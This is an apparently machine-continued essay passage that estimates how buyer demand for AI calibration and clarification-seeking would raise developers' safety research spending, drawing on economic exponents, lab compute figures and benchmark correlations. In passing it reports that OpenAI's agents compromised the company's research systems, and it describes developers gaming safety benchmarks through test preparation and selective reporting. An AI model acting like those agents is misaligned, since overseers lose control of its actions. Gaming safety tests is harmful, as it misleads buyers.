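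In medicine, newer models aren't always better. Flathers and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.9, 5.9 and 1.4 points out of 100 lower on mental health than the models the study treats as their predecessors, despite doing better on general benchmarks. Shorter replies might explain some of this, because the study didn't adjust for length. At the rate OpenAI uses to adjust for length, replies about 230 characters shorter would account for Sol's drop, but Kimi's replies would have to be almost 1,000 characters shorter. Vellum's length-adjusted figures show a similar decline on HealthBench Professional, from 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 to 56.6 for Fable 5.1. Models therefore seem to need some work specifically on medical conversation to do it well.

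The timing of OpenAI's progress is less informative. Its largest gain on HealthBench, from GPT-4o to o3, came before the company published the test, so publication can't have caused it. But physicians were already evaluating its models' replies by September 2024, and o3 was a much better reasoner than GPT-4o. OpenAI credits both better models and its work with physicians for its 2026 improvements but doesn't say how much each contributed.

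Customer demand and safety aims are harder to separate because they usually favour the same changes. Anthropic describes asking when uncertain as a safety property, but it also saves customers hours of wasted work. OpenAI has safety reasons to improve its medical answers and also sells products to clinicians and healthcare organisations. Between March and August 2026, its scores rose by 21 points on the test for clinicians and by only 5 on the general test. That could reflect demand from clinicians, but the clinical scores also started lower and had more room to rise. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra on its launch page as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", so it evidently expects alignment to attract customers.

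The two explanations predict different things where customers are indifferent. People in the Google study liked being asked about their health but were no more likely to choose the chatbot that did it. If that is typical, user demand poorly explains the improvement in context-seeking that OpenAI reports, and the physicians' criteria explain it better. A single study of 130 people can't establish this. Stronger evidence would come from cases where safe behavior disadvantages the customer, such as an agent that halts an overnight run because its next step might harm someone outside the company. The customer would lose a night's work and might suffer none of the harm, so a developer that trained its agents to stop there would probably have reasons other than sales.

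## How large an effect to expect in AI

Nobody has measured how AI research responds to demand for calibration, deliberation or clarification-seeking, so any estimate has to rely on data from other fields. In Acemoglu's figures, a 1% larger market shifted the long-run ratio between technologies by 0.11% in disease research and by 1.14% in automation. If AI behaves like disease research, a 10% rise in relative demand for a property will shift the ratio in its favour by about 1%, and a doubling will shift it by about 8%. If AI behaves like automation, the shifts will be about 11% and 120%.

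Both exponents describe market size (L in the two-good model), whereas a purchasing rule changes what buyers want (D). The model's exponent on D is at least 1, which supports the higher figure. But drug companies responded to expected revenue much less strongly than an exponent of 1 implies, and Dubois and colleagues' estimate of 0.23 would give shifts of about 2% and 17%. That estimate fits AI only roughly, because it describes the number of new drugs rather than a ratio between two technologies.

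### From percentages to dollars

Anthropic has published most of the figures needed to turn these percentages into money. It spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It also estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing during one week in July, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports. The scenario below needs six assumptions:

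- Anthropic keeps spending on computing at its first-half rate, or $17.9 billion a year.
- Half of that pays for research and half for serving customers, so research gets $8.9 billion.
- The week in July was typical, so safety gets 6% of the research money, or $537 million a year.
- Total research spending stays the same, so safety gains only what other research loses.
- The ratio of safety spending to other research spending moves by the same percentage as the technology ratio.
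- Safety work as a whole stands in for the properties that buyers want.

The table shows how much more Anthropic would eventually spend on computing for safety research each year.

| Exponent | Relative demand rises 10% | Relative demand doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (disease research) | $5 million | $40 million |
| 0.23 (drug revenue) | $11 million | $86 million |
| 1.14 (automation) | $58 million | $566 million |

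The first assumption is already out of date. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing contracts alone, and it has committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, mostly for computing (filing discussed in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If its spending doubles and the shares stay the same, every figure in the table doubles.

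The even split of computing between research and customers is a guess. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an illustrative company that gives 66% of its computing to capability research alone. If research took two-thirds of Anthropic's computing, the figures would be a third higher. The figures also leave out salaries.

The fifth assumption makes the top estimate slightly too large. In Acemoglu's model, research becomes more productive as a field grows, so a given shift in technology requires a smaller shift in research. With the path dependence he estimated for automation, the 11% shift would require only about 9% more research relative to other work.

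The last assumption probably matters most. Anthropic's 6% covers all safety work, most of which may be unrelated to calibration. If calibration received 4% of the safety computing, or about $20 million, a 10% rise in demand for calibration would add about half a million dollars at the middle exponent. But much of the work on deliberation is probably in the 94% that Anthropic doesn't count as safety.

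Extending the estimate from Anthropic to the whole industry is harder. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing (capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cites press reports of the audited accounts). The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. These figures roughly indicate total spending but not how much goes to safety. The exponents imply a proportional increase in what a company already spends on safety, so a developer with Anthropic's research budget that gave safety 2% instead of 6% would add about $4 million, compared with $11 million for Anthropic.

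Safety has no sales figure of its own, but if 6% of Anthropic's revenue pays for it, the same as its share of research, buyers spend about $1.95 billion a year on safety at the first-half rate. Raising relative demand by 10% would then take another $195 million a year, about twice the yearly value of the contract that the Pentagon gave Anthropic in 2025. At the middle exponent, each extra dollar of demand would bring about 6 cents of safety research, the same as Finkelstein found for vaccine trials. The match is partly luck, since the 6% of revenue is invented, but it suggests that the $11 million estimate is not absurd.

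### Properties that improve anyway

The exponents already exclude research that would have happened without the extra demand, because the better studies used changes in demand that had outside causes, such as ageing. But extra research on a property can still be worth little if the property would have improved with the next model anyway. The same estimated increase in research is therefore worth much less for some properties than for others.

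In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for properties that improve with general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics and reading tests. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, and a negative one means more capable models tended to do worse on safety. The capability benchmarks themselves had an average correlation of 67.5%.

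| Benchmark or measure | What it tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Brier score | Accuracy and calibration combined | 95.5% |
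| Calibration error | Calibration alone | 20.1% |

The last two rows compare calibration with accuracy on the same multiple-choice test instead of with the capability score. A buyer who paid for better Brier scores would mostly be paying for knowledge. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has a Brier score of 0.24, while one that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% has a score of 0.09, even though both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score is useful for comparing two versions of one model, but a contract that compares different models should use calibration error as well.

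The low correlation for calibration error is encouraging for anyone who wants to subsidise calibration, because general progress wasn't improving it. Ren and colleagues also found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in models trained only to predict text. The usual chat training seems to have made calibration worse, so developers may be able to achieve some of the improvement buyers want just by avoiding that damage.

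These results describe the models of 2024, and a correlation between models doesn't show what a subsidy would have achieved. More recent results are mostly similar. In the 2026 tests of coding agents, models that built better software also understood their clients' requirements better, with a correlation of 0.89. Agreeable answers were still common in the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested. Two years of rapid progress also hadn't automatically made models admit when they didn't know something. Of the two leading models on the AA-Omniscience test, the more accurate one was about six times as likely as the other to give a wrong answer, rather than admit ignorance, when it didn't give the right one.

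Another way to judge additionality is to look at what companies research without being paid to. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback and 24% were about interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Only three papers (4%) were about honest AI, which includes communicating beliefs accurately. None covered safety between several AI systems or controlling systems that might be misaligned.

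Delaney and colleagues explain the pattern by companies' incentives. Safety research can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots far more helpful, so companies had a strong reason to pay for it. They had much less reason to build deliberately deceptive models for study, research how AI systems interact, or develop new designs that are safe from the start. Delaney and colleagues expected these three areas to progress slowly without outside money.

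They did not put controlling misaligned systems in that group, even though they had found no papers on it, and later events supported that choice. In 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* listed oversight of the company's own AI agents as one of three things the company would measure publicly. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents compromised its research systems. Neither company needed a subsidy once its own agents had become a risk to it. A funder who had paid for this work in 2024 might have brought it forward by a year or two. The 2024 count is also a poor guide to spending, because it misses unpublished research and because a paper on interpretability may cost far more or less than one on honesty.

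### Paying for the test

Weak measurement is a reason to expect a smaller effect, because buyers can reward only what they can test, and developers can spend the extra money on preparing for tests. For example, a developer could train a model to ask clarifying questions when a request resembles those in a well-known benchmark, but the model might still guess in ordinary use.

Companies can also choose which results to report. Ren and colleagues describe BBQ, a test of social bias with two kinds of questions. Some lack the information needed to answer them. The rest include it, so they mainly test reading comprehension, and the test's creators added them for comparison. Scores on the comparison questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind and others reported them as evidence of safety. Scores on the questions with missing information fell slightly as capability rose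 (a correlation of −37.3%). A buyer interested in clarification-seeking would want the scores on the questions with missing information, but might be shown only the comparison scores.

Buyers could instead ask for evidence of how much research a developer does. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every use of their computing so that auditors can check how much goes to capability research. They think extra safeguards could limit the auditors' error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to verify a large change, such as the cut in capability research from 66% to 20% of computing in their example. But a 10% rise in demand would raise safety's share of Anthropic's research computing from 6% to between 6.1% and 6.6%, and an audit with that much error would probably miss it.

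No study shows how much of the extra money developers would spend on appearances. If they spent a third of it that way, about $7.5 million of the $11 million at the middle exponent would go to real improvement. Today's share could be lower, since models score almost the same on AA-Omniscience's private questions as on its public ones.

### Months instead of years

The figures in the table are long-run effects, and a policy may end before research has fully adjusted. The White House guidance on language models, for example, is due to last two years. In energy, a little over half of the response in patents came within five years. At about that pace, with half of the remaining adjustment completed every five years, a two-year rule would achieve only 24% of its long-run effect. AI developers replace their models within months, so they may adjust faster. If they completed half of the remaining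 adjustment every year, the same rule would achieve 75%, or about $5.6 million of the $7.5 million.

AI development also seems to be getting faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It thought help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI.

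Faster development raises the estimated effect of a short policy, but it also shortens the time the effect lasts. Most of the evidence suggests that research returns to its earlier direction when a temporary policy ends, and AI companies could reverse course as quickly as they responded. A developer also has to preserve good calibration each time it trains a new model, whereas a vaccine stays effective after the subsidy for developing it ends. Faster development also doesn't help with inherently slow research, such as year-long tests of whether a system stays honest.

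### Moving computers instead of scientists

Scientists are expensive to redirect, as Myers found in medical research, but AI research increasingly depends on AI agents, which are not tied to one subject. In August 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI published an update in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the ratio had reached 5.7 by October and that the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices. The heaviest users used as much as $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). At the median, 250 working days would come to $600,000 a year, enough to make computing a large part of the cost of employing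 a researcher.

OpenAI's September report also shows that a company can move computing between projects much faster than a grant programme could move its scientists to new subjects. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing used to train and experiment on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this computing and that the total fell by only about 2%.

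However, researchers used the computing for whatever they wanted to do next, which was mostly training and testing other models, so it didn't go to safety by default. The previous three weeks are a better example of a move toward safety. After OpenAI discovered on 20 July that agents had compromised its research systems, it paused some training and used most of the computing for the remaining Astra-class experiments to test safety and security improvements. Its managers did this because of a danger inside the company, without any change in what customers would pay for.

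People also still decide what the agents work on. OpenAI says its staff set research priorities and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what agents produce. Between January and July, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents are becoming more independent. By October they completed 35% of tasks of that length without help, up from 13% in March, although The Rundown AI notes that researchers may have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, by a measure that relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A funder who wants more calibration research therefore still has to persuade someone to pursue it, but that person may need fewer colleagues and less time to learn the subject.

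AI research is easier to redirect than drug research, which raises the estimate, perhaps by a lot. If drug research responded so weakly only because scientists were reluctant to change subjects, the exponent for AI might rise to 1, the lowest value the two-good model predicts, because computing moves freely. A 10% rise in demand would then add about $50 million a year in the long run. After the same deductions for test preparation and for a two-year policy, about $25 million would remain, compared with $5.6 million at an exponent of 0.23. The true figure is probably closer to $5.6 million, because Dubois and colleagues attribute the weak response mainly to causes that computing doesn't remove, such as companies using up the easiest ideas first.

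Automation could also work against alignment research. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of requests to check on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models, so they speed up some kinds of work far more than others. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and much alignment research begins with a question that nobody has specified. If agents doubled the productivity of capability research but raised that of alignment research by only half, alignment research would become 25% less productive relative to capability research. Under either of Acemoglu's estimates of how easily one technology replaces another, that would more than cancel the effect of a 10% rise in demand. Calibration research would suffer less than work on most other alignment problems, because an agent can run an experiment and measure the calibration error without waiting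 for a person to judge the result.
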